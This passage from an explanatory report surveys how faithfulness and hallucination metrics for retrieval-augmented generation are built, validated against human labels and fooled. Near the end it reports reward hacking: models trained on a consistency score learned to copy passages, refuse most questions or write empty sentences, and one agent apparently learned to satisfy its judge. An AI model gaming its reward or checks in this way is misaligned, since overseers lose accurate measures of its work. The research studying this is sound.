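The claim recall of 4/4 means that the retrieved passages support every claim in the reference answer, so a developer would work on the generator. The claim about the museum's location is true but counts as a hallucination because the reference answer leaves it out. If the reference answer mentioned the station, the same claim would count as self-knowledge. The accuracy of these labels therefore depends on the quality of the reference answers.

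Ru and colleagues ran eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. When GPT-4 answered from passages found by E5-Mistral, a vector retriever, the passages supported 92.9% of its claims, but the reference answers supported only 62.0%. Another 32.4% were supported by a passage but not by the reference. A check for consistency with the passages would accept all of these claims, but Ru and colleagues count them as noise that the generator should have left out, although many could be true details that the reference omitted.

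The separate scores are most useful when a change helps one part of a system and hurts another. Ru and colleagues added instructions to the generator's prompt to keep to the passages, use more of the relevant information and ignore the rest. Faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6% and context utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%, because the generator was using more of everything it received.

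Two annotators judged 280 pairs of answers to test how well RAGChecker agrees with people. Its overall score correlated with their preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the best RAGAS score and 0.70 between the two annotators. They judged correctness, completeness and overall quality, so this result doesn't show that RAGChecker measures faithfulness better than RAGAS. Other researchers have since used RAGChecker to diagnose their systems, for example in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025).

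### A panel of judges and a rule against evasive answers

Google's *FACTS Grounding* benchmark marks each response as pass or fail instead of measuring the share of its claims that are supported (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. A response passes only if every claim that needs support has it, so one unsupported claim fails even a long response.

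Three models judged each response: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A system's score is the share of responses that each judge passed, averaged over the three. Jacovi and colleagues used a panel because models tend to favour their own outputs, and the three judges were also among the models being evaluated.

A system could do well on such a test by saying very little. If a user asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy given in a report, the system could reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report fully supports this reply, but the user learns almost nothing from it. The three judges therefore also check whether each response properly addresses the request. A response that fails all three checks counts as a failure, however well supported it is. This rule lowered scores by 1 to 5 percentage points.

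This rule catches only the worst cases. On a separate set of 450 labelled responses, Claude missed 63% of those that people considered inadequate, Gemini missed 74% and GPT-4o missed 81%. Requiring all three to agree makes the rule even more lenient. A fair test of the rule would be the sentence "The museum is open on Sundays and charges adults for entry", which the passages support but which gives neither the hours nor the price.

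*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark with a revised prompt and two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept the rule on evasive answers. On 320 responses that people had labelled, the revised prompt raised the share of unsupported responses that GPT-5 caught from 28% to 68%, but it also raised the share of good responses that GPT-5 rejected from 7% to 27%. The new prompt mostly made the judge stricter, which would lower every system's score even if the systems stayed the same.

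### Claim by claim or one verdict

Jacovi and colleagues tried several prompts for reaching a final pass-or-fail verdict. One asked the judge to reason step by step and then rule on the whole response, while others had it go through smaller parts of the response first. The table compares the whole-response prompt with the prompt they selected for each judge, on 402 labelled responses.

| Judge | Whole response: bad ones caught | Whole response: good ones rejected | In parts: bad ones caught | In parts: good ones rejected |
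|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 7% | 55% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 1% | 68% | 17% |

With the whole-response prompt, two of the judges passed nearly every response. Balanced accuracy was 50 to 60%, and judging the responses part by part raised it to 69 to 75%. Because most of the responses were good, plain accuracy would have hidden this improvement for GPT-4o, whose score fell from 85% to 81%.

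The gain is probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the best prompts using the same responses they used to measure it. Some detailed prompts also worked for only some judges. The sentence-by-sentence prompt worked well for Gemini and GPT-4o but led Claude to reject 35% of the good responses.

Splitting has done less well in other tests. In a comparison by Roy Dipta and colleagues, all eight existing splitting methods did worse on average than asking directly for a verdict. Text length may explain the difference. Their tests mostly used single claims, which leave little to split, whereas the FACTS responses are long, and a judge can easily overlook one bad sentence among many good ones.

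How the verdicts are combined also affects agreement with people. RAGAS gives the museum answer 0.60, while the FACTS rule fails it. Under that rule, a single rejected claim fails the whole answer, so answers with more claims are more likely to fail by mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 23% of fully supported answers with five claims and 64% of those with 20.

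People may not apply the strict rule themselves. *Averaging Bias* compares people's labels for whole summaries with two ways of combining a model's verdicts on single sentences. On the largest collection, the average of Qwen3-32B's verdicts correlated with the human labels at 0.47, and the strict rule at 0.39. In summaries that people had passed but five models had all flagged, a manual check confirmed errors in 24 of 27 suspect sentences. A metric that averages can therefore agree with people partly because both are lenient.

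The extra computation needed to check claims depends on how often the judge has to read the passages. A single verdict takes one call to the model. RAGAS takes two, but only the second includes the passages, and the judge checks all the claims together in that call. Checking each claim in a separate call repeats the passages every time, so with five claims and 3,000 tokens of passages, the judge would read 15,000 tokens of passages instead of 3,000.

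Even claim-by-claim checking is cheap with short answers and a small model. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) generated 1,500 answers with GPT-4o-mini and had it score each on four measures. The whole experiment took five and a half hours and cost about $11, or less than a cent per answer. A panel multiplies the cost by the number of judges, so *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) kept a single judge, although a majority vote of three was often more accurate.

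### Claims that the source does not cover

Bal and Puhan's results also show how a faithfulness score can reward a system for having no source. They compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions, keeping everything else the same, and added a system that received no passages. They used DeepEval, an open-source evaluation library, to calculate the scores. Context precision here measures how relevant the retrieved passages were.

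| Retrieval | Context precision | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0.809 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Vector and keyword search | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Vector search with a reranker | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Several rewordings of the question | 0.671 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Vector search that favours varied passages | 0.824 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

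The system without passages had the highest faithfulness because DeepEval took off points only for claims that contradicted the passages. With no passages, there was nothing to contradict. The museum answer shows the difference between this rule and the one in RAGAS:

| Rule | With the three passages | With no passages |
|---|---|---|
| Count supported claims | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Count claims that are not contradicted | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1 |

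Under the second rule, the museum's location costs nothing, and neither would any other invention on a subject that the passages don't mention.

Bal and Puhan identify the 0.978 score as an artifact and warn against interpreting faithfulness on its own. But they conclude from the narrow range of the other scores, 0.893 to 0.902, that their prompt suppressed hallucination whatever the retriever found. The scores can't support that conclusion, because if DeepEval ignored unsupported claims, the generator could have added many of them without lowering its score. The same model also wrote and judged the answers, which may have raised all the scores.

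A metric's name doesn't show which rule it follows. Bal and Puhan first describe faithfulness as whether the passages support every claim, and later, when explaining the odd result, as the absence of contradictions. A team can test its tool by scoring a few detailed answers against an empty source. If the scores are close to 1, the tool counts unsupported claims as faithful.

It is better to have the judge choose between "supported", "contradicted" and "unsupported" and to report all three shares. For the museum answer, these are 60%, 20% and 20%. The sentence-by-sentence prompt for FACTS Grounding has a fourth label for text that needs no support, such as a greeting. Without it, a greeting could be labeled "unsupported" and lower the answer's score.

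The answer "I don't know" contains no factual claims, so its faithfulness score is 0/0, which a program may record as 1, 0 or a missing value. In *ragR*, such an answer gets 0 for answer relevance even when refusing was correct. Rehman and colleagues therefore used only questions that the documents could answer. A team that tests with unanswerable questions should count refusals separately and exclude them from the faithfulness average.

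### Checking an agent step by step

When an agent searches repeatedly, a mistake in an early round can lead to a final answer that still follows from the reasoning just before it. Suppose a visitor asks for the last train on Sunday that would give them an hour at the museum. The agent retrieves the passage on opening hours, writes that the museum closes at 17:00, searches for trains arriving by 16:00 and recommends one. The search and the answer both fit that closing time, but the agent misread the passage, and the visitor will arrive as the museum is closing.

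Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, propose a separate check for each of these links:

- Information to thinking: does the agent's reasoning after a search make proper use of what it found? An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides.
- Thinking to search: does the next query follow from a gap that the reasoning identified? An entailment model and the same judge each give a verdict.
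- Thinking to answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer? For short answers, a program simply looks for the answer's words in the reasoning.

They applied the checks to agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives results for four versions with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The second and third columns use the LLM judge's verdicts.

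| Agent | Correct answers | Information to thinking | Thinking to search | Thinking to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43% | 56% | 82% | 77% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for its output format | 44% | 24% | 83% | 12% |
| ReSearch | 41% | 59% | 81% | 91% |
| DeSA | 42% | 16% | 26% | 49% |

The four were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how well their steps fit together. A test of final answers alone would have missed this difference, which would matter to anyone who relies on the written reasoning to check an answer.

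An agent can score low without having misread its documents. Zhou and colleagues found that the version of Search-R1 with the extra reward often searched again immediately, without discussing what it had retrieved. It may have ignored the documents or used them without writing anything down. The check covers only the written reasoning, so it cannot distinguish the two.

The word search in the last check is also crude, since it would pass an answer that the reasoning mentioned and then rejected. Zhou and colleagues chose it because the entailment model often classified short answers as unsupported even when they followed from the reasoning.

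They also used the checks to train a new agent with a method called VERITAS. Calling a large judge at every step would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate one on the first check. The smaller model matched one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples, and the large judge matched 85.

VERITAS rewards the agent for correct answers and, to a smaller extent, for using the information it found. Over seven question sets, its average information-to-thinking score was 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Search-R1, and it answered 44.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.1%. When the researchers gave the extra reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the information-to-thinking score was higher, at 0.77, but only 43.3% of the answers were correct. They suspect that the agent had learned to satisfy the judge.

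That suspicion also applies, less strongly, to the main result, because the same small judge produced both the training rewards and the final scores. To find out whether the agent's reasoning had improved, the researchers would need scores from people or from a judge that wasn't used in training.

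## Testing a metric against human judgement

Before relying on a consistency metric, a team should compare its results with human judgements of the team's own outputs, because published scores may not hold for those outputs. *RAGognizer* compares how well LettuceDetect and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck evaluate whole answers. LettuceDetect had the higher AUROC on RAGTruth's questions (91.9% to 63.1%), but MiniCheck had the higher AUROC on another dataset, RAGognize (83.5% to 65.8%).

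### A validation procedure

1. Collect real outputs and their sources from every system the metric will score.
2. Write labelling rules, try them on about 30 outputs and revise them.
3. Have at least two people label each output without seeing each other's labels or the metric's.
4. Settle disagreements by discussion or by asking more people.
5. Divide the labelled outputs in half. Choose the metric's prompt and cut-off score on one half.
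6. Test the metric on the other half. Report the share of good outputs it passes and the share of bad outputs it catches as separate figures.

For the first step, the number of bad outputs matters more than the total. One set of 558 news summaries in LLM-AggreFact contains only 57 unsupported ones. The system described in *GauntletScore* had a balanced accuracy of 76.5% on this set, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 69.8% to 83.0%, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If one answer in ten is bad, a team would need to sample about 570 answers at random to get the same precision.

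Selecting outputs that are likely to contain errors reduces the labelling needed to find them, but the resulting sample can't show how common errors are. For example, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built the TRIVIA+ collection from questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Selecting outputs by the scores of the metric under test is worse, because it also distorts the share of errors the metric appears to catch.

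Chen and colleagues had people label each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and counted supplementary sentences as consistent. Each answer took the strictest label given to any of its sentences. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore began with two people per sentence, added two more if the first two disagreed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority. Later they used the pattern of disagreements to identify and remove the least reliable annotators, and assigned three people to each remaining answer.

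Discussion is the other way to settle disagreements. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, label summaries independently and then discuss their differences. Annotators who were confident could keep their original label. Agreement was sometimes no better than chance in the first round, but it rose considerably after discussion. A team should also report the agreement from before discussion, since the judgements are no longer independent afterwards.

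In a trial run of 30 summaries, Bao and colleagues found that their annotators didn't know the vocabulary of European sports and that many source passages contradicted themselves. They removed the contradictory passages. A team testing its own system should keep such documents, because real answers will draw on them. It should also write a rule for what counts as support when a source contradicts itself.

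The fifth step matters because a cut-off that works on one collection may fail on the next. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each question it is asked, on 44 benchmarks of unsupported claims and other failures. Its probabilities ranked outputs well, but they were often too high or too low overall. Choosing a cut-off using ten labelled outputs helped where Jev flagged too few outputs at the usual cut-off of 0.5. But it lowered F1 by 0.025 on the benchmarks with the best-checked labels, so ten is probably too few.

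The prompt needs the same care. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Cohen's kappa between GPT-5-mini's verdicts and the reference labels ranged from 0.19 to about 0.77, depending on the prompt and setting. If a team tries many prompts and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. Choosing the prompt on one half of the labelled examples and testing it on the other removes this bias, provided that answers based on the same document stay in the same half.

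Guo and colleagues also found wrong labels in three benchmarks by examining cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the label. This is an efficient check, but correcting labels only in those cases can raise the metric's score and never lower it. A fair check would also include some cases where the metric and the label agree.

### How far people agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, corrected for chance:

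α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two people label the same 100 sentences, each marks 90 as consistent, and they disagree on ten. They would disagree by chance on about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the sentences, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44, although they agreed on 90%.

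In the data for QAGS, Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators and found an alpha of 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.34 for XSum. Annotators therefore disagreed about half as often as chance would predict on the first set and two-thirds as often on the second. The instructions also told them to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so some labels reflect grammar rather than factual consistency.

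Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect metric can get. Suppose a metric is right on a share a of outputs and the labels are right on a share r. If their mistakes are independent, the metric will agree with the labels on this share of outputs:

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

With labels from one annotator who is right 77% of the time, a perfect metric would score 77%, and a metric that is right 90% of the time would score 72%. Taking the majority vote of three such annotators would raise the perfect metric's score to 87% if the annotators made independent mistakes. They probably don't, because a confusing passage can mislead all three.

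An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this formula well. Their LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with 74.9% of the final human labels on TRIVIA+. When they reversed 15% of the labels at random, its score fell to 66.4%, close to the 67.4% that the formula predicts. When they replaced 15% of the labels with those of annotators who had disagreed with the majority, its score fell only to 70.7%. People tend to disagree about cases on which the judge is already unreliable, so changing those labels lowers its score less.

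A judge can score higher when tested against another language model's labels than against human labels. With three examples in its prompt, the judge agreed with 73.8% of the human labels but 93.0% of the labels from a language model, which were themselves only about 75% accurate. A team that saves money by having one model check another may therefore mistake shared errors for accuracy.

Even careful people disagree about several kinds of statement. The examples below use the museum's passages, which say that it is open daily and that adults pay 12 euros.

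| Statement | Why people disagree | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is open on Christmas Day. | "Open daily" seems to imply it, but many museums close on holidays. | Accept an inference only if no ordinary exception would make it false. |
| The museum stands next to the central station. | An annotator who lives nearby knows that it is true. | Ignore anything the passages don't say. |
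| Tickets are cheap. | The passages give a price, but "cheap" has no fixed meaning. | Label opinions separately and leave them out of the score. |

Bao and colleagues gave such cases their own labels. An addition is "benign" if common knowledge or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it, "questionable" if the verdict depends on who judges it, and "unwanted" if it is clearly an error. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear labels, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when the researchers merged benign cases with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they also included questionable cases as a third category. Better training can reduce careless mistakes, but settling what "cheap" means takes a written rule, and another team may choose a different one.

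### The labelled collections

The SummaC and AggreFact benchmarks both combine earlier sets of news summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* notes that most of the summaries in both came from models older than ChatGPT, such as BART and PEGASUS, whose errors may be easier to recognise. The table compares these collections with the three that researchers now use most for RAG.

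| Collection | Size | Origin of the errors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Six datasets | Mostly older summarization systems | Each summary: consistent or not |
| AggreFact | 1,116 test summaries in the version that LLM-AggreFact uses | Older summarization systems | Each summary: consistent or not |
| RAGTruth | About 18,000 responses | Six models from 2023, answering questions, describing businesses and summarizing news | Unsupported or contradicted words, in four types |
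| LLM-AggreFact | 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets | Mostly language models | Each claim: supported or not |
| FaithBench | 660 summaries at first, later 750 | Ten models from 2024, on articles where detectors often disagreed | Words marked as unwanted, benign or questionable |

RAGTruth's labels separate conflicts with the source from "baseless" additions and divide each group into evident and subtle cases. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's question-answering part has 5,767 answers to 989 questions. The share of answers with an error ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. A detector could therefore score fairly well by recognising the style of the weaker models, as some metrics did with older summarization systems.

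LLM-AggreFact has grown since MiniCheck was tested on about 13,000 of its claims. RAGTruth now supplies 16,371 of the benchmark's test claims, more than half. But each of the 11 datasets counts equally in the average, so each claim in a small dataset affects the score more. One dataset has only 57 unsupported summaries, and one more correct verdict on those raises the overall score by 0.08 points. The same improvement on RAGTruth would take more than 20 additional correct verdicts.

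FaithBench is hard by design. Bao and colleagues selected articles whose summaries five detectors often disagreed about, then had people label those summaries. This selection saves effort, but it puts those five detectors at a disadvantage. It also makes a low score on FaithBench weak evidence of how a metric would do on ordinary answers.

### Recent scores

| Collection | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
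| LLM-AggreFact | GauntletScore, which combines three models | 79.5% balanced accuracy |
| LLM-AggreFact | Nimble, the best single model | 79.5% balanced accuracy |
| RAGTruth | Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, trained on labelled examples | 91.8–93.5% AUROC |
| RAGTruth | GPT-5.4-mini, without training | 82.0–88.8% AUROC |
| FaithBench | o3-mini, without examples | 68.8% balanced accuracy |
| FaithBench | o3-mini, with labelled summaries of the same article | 84.0% balanced accuracy |

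The LLM-AggreFact results are from November 2026. GauntletScore's lead over Nimble was 0.06 points, less than the effect of one of those 57 summaries, and its confidence interval was about two points wide. The top five published systems were within one point of each other, so their order means little. All the top systems scored only 59 to 61% on one of the datasets, ExpertQA. Either its claims are unusually hard or many of its labels are doubtful, and the scores can't show which.

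The RAGTruth results come from *SIRIN* (2026) and give the range over the three tasks. A small model trained on labelled examples did better than a newer commercial model given only a prompt. Like LettuceDetect, the small model had probably learned the definition of an error used in RAGTruth, so a team that defines errors differently should expect worse results from it.

The FaithBench results date from 2025, and newer judges may do better. o3-mini improved from 68.8% to 84.0% when it was shown nine other summaries of the same article with the errors that people had marked in them. This works well for a leaderboard that uses the same articles for every model, but it would not help with a visitor's new question, because nobody has labelled any answers to it.

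Real sources are often longer than those in these collections. RAGTruth's question-answering passages average about 1,300 characters, while the sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 and can be as long as 94,000. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' judge had an F1 of 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000.

### How the design of a test affects the score

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare the benchmarks used to test such detectors and argue that a score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. They identify three choices that affect the score: how the errors arose, which types of error the labels distinguish, and whether the benchmark scores individual words, claims or whole answers.

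Errors can occur naturally, or researchers can provoke them (for example, by withholding a document) or write them deliberately. Deliberate errors are often much easier to find. Chen and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three collections in turn. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but 0.67 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors were natural. On HaluEval, the trained model had probably learned to recognize deliberately wrong answers.

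The choice of labels determines which statements count as errors. RAGTruth's annotators would mark the museum's location as baseless, because no passage mentions the station. FaithBench's annotators might call it benign, and Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as consistent when they scored detectors. A metric that flags the statement would therefore be marked correct on RAGTruth but could be marked wrong on FaithBench.

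The way a test handles human labels can change published results. With almost the same prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% on FaithBench in Bao and colleagues' test and 62.5% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The later test left out summaries labelled benign or questionable and used the majority label instead of the most severe one. It also had somewhat more articles, but the change in labels is the likelier reason for the higher score.

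The unit of scoring can have an even larger effect. Belikova and Rykov scored one identical prediction against marked characters, words, names and sentences, each with its usual measure, and the result ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. Suppose a detector marks "17:00" in the museum's first sentence, while the annotator marked "10:00 to 17:00". Both have found the wrong closing time, but the score depends on what the test compares:

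| What the test compares | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact boundaries of the marked text | 0 |
| Individual characters (5 of 14 found, none wrong) | F1 = 0.53 |
| Sentences containing an error | 1 |

People also disagree about where a hallucination starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov used 154 texts from Mu-SHROOM, a collection that keeps each annotator's marks. They treated one person's marks as a detector's prediction and compared them with the text that a majority of the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.65 for characters and 0.29 for exact boundaries. A detector with a character F1 of 0.6 may be close to human performance on these texts, but human performance will differ on others.

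Belikova and Rykov also propose a measure that gives full credit for any prediction inside the text that annotators marked. A held-out annotator, compared with everything that any of the others had marked, scored 0.75 on this measure and 0.07 on exact boundaries. But a detector that marked a single character in each error would score 1.00 while covering only 3% of the marked text, so they recommend reporting the measure with a measure of overlap.

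### Single outputs and whole systems

People commonly use a metric to decide whether a particular answer is safe to show, or to decide which of two systems makes fewer errors. The same metric can work well for one of these uses and badly for the other.

Suppose systems A and B each give 100 answers, and people find 10 bad answers from A and 20 from B. Two metrics check all 200:

| | Flags for system A | Flags for system B | Balanced accuracy |
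|---|---|---|---|
| True result | 10 | 20 | |
| Metric 1 | 27 (9 bad, 18 good) | 22 (18 bad, 4 good) | 89% |
| Metric 2 | 10 (2 bad, 8 good) | 20 (6 bad, 14 good) | 57% |

Metric 1 catches 27 of the 30 bad answers and passes 148 of the 170 good ones, so it is useful for checking single answers. But most of its false alarms are on A's answers, perhaps because A rephrases its sources more, so it ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Metric 2 misses 22 of the 30 bad answers, yet it estimates both error rates exactly because, for each system, it raises as many false alarms as it misses errors. TREC's comparison of GPT-4o with human assessors found a milder form of this second pattern. The two often disagreed on single citations, but their judgements ranked whole runs similarly.

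Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five metrics on LLM-AggreFact and found that metrics with similar scores could differ greatly in which claims they flagged. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy and GPT-4 Turbo 76.2%. Yet on five of the 14 datasets in their version, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either metric were flagged by both. On ExpertQA, the two had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

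A metric's mistakes can bias its estimate of a system's error rate. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five metrics had a balanced accuracy of 68 to 72%, but three underestimated every system's error rate and the other two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's worst estimate was 12.9 percentage points too low for single claims and 29.8 points too low for whole summaries. The error is larger for summaries because a summary counts as bad if any of its claims is unsupported, so missing a single unsupported claim can cause the metric to label a bad summary as good.

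Godbole and Jia also compared pairs of systems on eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs and MiniCheck about 20%. In each error, the metric either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. Neither metric reversed a significant difference. This is reassuring for large gaps between systems, but each dataset had at most six systems, which is too few to measure reliably how well a metric ranks them.

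The best cut-off also depends on what the metric is used for. For RAGTruth's questions, Godbole and Jia chose a cut-off for MiniCheck using labelled answers from one system, then estimated the error rates of the other five. With the standard cut-off, the estimates were off by an average of 14.4 points. The cut-off with the best balanced accuracy raised the average error to 20.2 points, while the one that matched the first system's true error rate reduced it to 3.4. A team can also keep its cut-off and correct the estimated rate afterwards. A team that uses one metric both to block bad answers and to report an error rate may need a separate cut-off for each, and labelled answers from every system it wants to compare.

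## How consistency metrics are misled

A metric can agree with human labels for the wrong reason. If the consistent answers in a test set also share more words with their sources, a metric that only measures shared words will score well there and fail elsewhere. Ramprasad and Wallace (*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, 2024) looked for such shortcuts in six metrics: QuestEval, the trained version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality) and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, prompted for a score.

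### Easy and hard cases

To test how well surface features alone predict human labels, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network on six such features of each summary. These included the share of the summary's names that appear in the source, the share of its words that are not in the source, and how much shorter it is than the source.

They then used the network to sort other labelled summaries and claims. A case was easy if the network predicted the correct label with high confidence, hard if it predicted the wrong label with high confidence, and medium if its confidence was low. The museum answer's first sentence would probably be a hard case, because nearly all its words fit the passage on opening hours but the closing time is wrong.

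All six metrics did best on the easy cases and much worse on the hard ones. Performance dropped sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and the LLM judge. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same surface features as the network.

Wrong human labels could also cause some of the drop. If a label is wrong and the network predicts the right one, the network counts as mistaken and the case is classed as hard. A metric that judges the case correctly then counts as mistaken too. Measuring the size of this effect would require relabeling the hard cases.

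### Corrections and harmless edits

Comparing two versions of the same summary avoids most of this problem. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and had then corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score than the original.

They also had a GPT-4 model edit the summaries in eight ways that should not affect consistency. The edits included paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms, reordering sentences, rephrasing statements as negations, and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good metric's score should hardly change.

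Only the LLM judge reliably distinguished corrections from harmless edits. QuestEval's scores did not change meaningfully after corrections. SummaC and the three trained models scored summaries much higher when an irrelevant sentence from the source was added, often raising the score at least as much as they did for a real correction.

MiniCheck and UniEval also often gave a summary a lower score when it was reworded using negation, even though the meaning stayed the same. For example, one summary said that an author mistakenly believed their ACT, a college entrance exam, was on a certain day. The edited version said the author did not realize that the exam was not on the day they thought.

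Averaging support scores across sentences can explain why adding a source sentence raises an answer's score. The museum answer scored 0.51 with the simple version of SummaC. Correcting the closing time might raise the first sentence's support from 0.10 to 0.97, and the average to 0.73. Adding four sentences copied from the museum's founding history, each with a support score of 0.99, would raise the average to 0.75. The metric would be working as defined, because a larger share of the answer would have support, but the closing time would still be wrong and the visitor would arrive too late.

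The edits may contain some errors, because Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked them. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the test on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. It used a larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, that could read a whole document at once. MiniCheck's scores changed very little with most edits, but negation still misled it, especially in the legal texts. UniEval failed on negation in all three collections, and AlignScore's scores for legal summaries fell sharply after paraphrasing.

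Mujahid and colleagues tested only whether scores stay the same when they should. A metric that gave every summary the same score would pass this test, so stability is useful only in a metric that also detects errors.

### Sentences with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace next tried to raise the scores on purpose. They collected the summaries that each metric had scored highest and found word pairs that were unusually common in them, including "the document" and "document discusses". They then added to summaries either the fragment "the document discusses" or a full sentence such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses.", neither of which gives any information about the subject.

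| Metric | Summary | Original score | With the added words | Added words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding has benefits for confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

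Ramprasad and Wallace picked these examples because the effect was large. On average, the added words raised the scores of these four metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. The increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. The LLM judge's scores barely changed.

Text that needs no support can also lower a score. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that RAGAS counted the statement "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and sums calculated from figures in the source. RAGAS matched a person's judgment of whether a response contained any unsupported claim on 15 of 20 responses, while a judge designed for the task matched it on 19. FACTS Grounding has an extra label for text that needs no support, which should reduce both kinds of error.

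### Training on the score

No ordinary system would end its answers with "the document discusses". But Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that a system trained to raise its consistency score may learn other tricks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of its sentences that MiniCheck accepted. They then tried adding a penalty, either for drifting too far from the original model or for copying. The table gives results on ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions with several short answers each.

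| Version | Consistency score | Words copied from the passages | Words per answer | Refusals | Short answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Trained on the score | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The score rose in every case, but the answers became less complete. Without a penalty, the model mostly copied short pieces of the passages. With the penalty for drifting, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the penalty for copying, the model refused to answer most questions and wrote many sentences that added nothing beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

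Copying helps because copied sentences seldom contain errors. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked as unsupported 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied.

Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to sentences that the model had written itself, that added information beyond the question, and that the passages supported. They tested this method with four models on five question sets, using checkers not used in training. In the median case, the error rate among self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two LLM judges rated the overall answers about the same as before training, so the method improved reliability more than overall quality.

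### When the source contradicts the judge's knowledge

The LLM judge did best in Ramprasad and Wallace's other tests, but its parametric knowledge can interfere when it conflicts with the source. To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, which pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions and includes articles altered to support the false versions. The judge scored a supported and an unsupported summary against each article. The table illustrates the design with an invented example.

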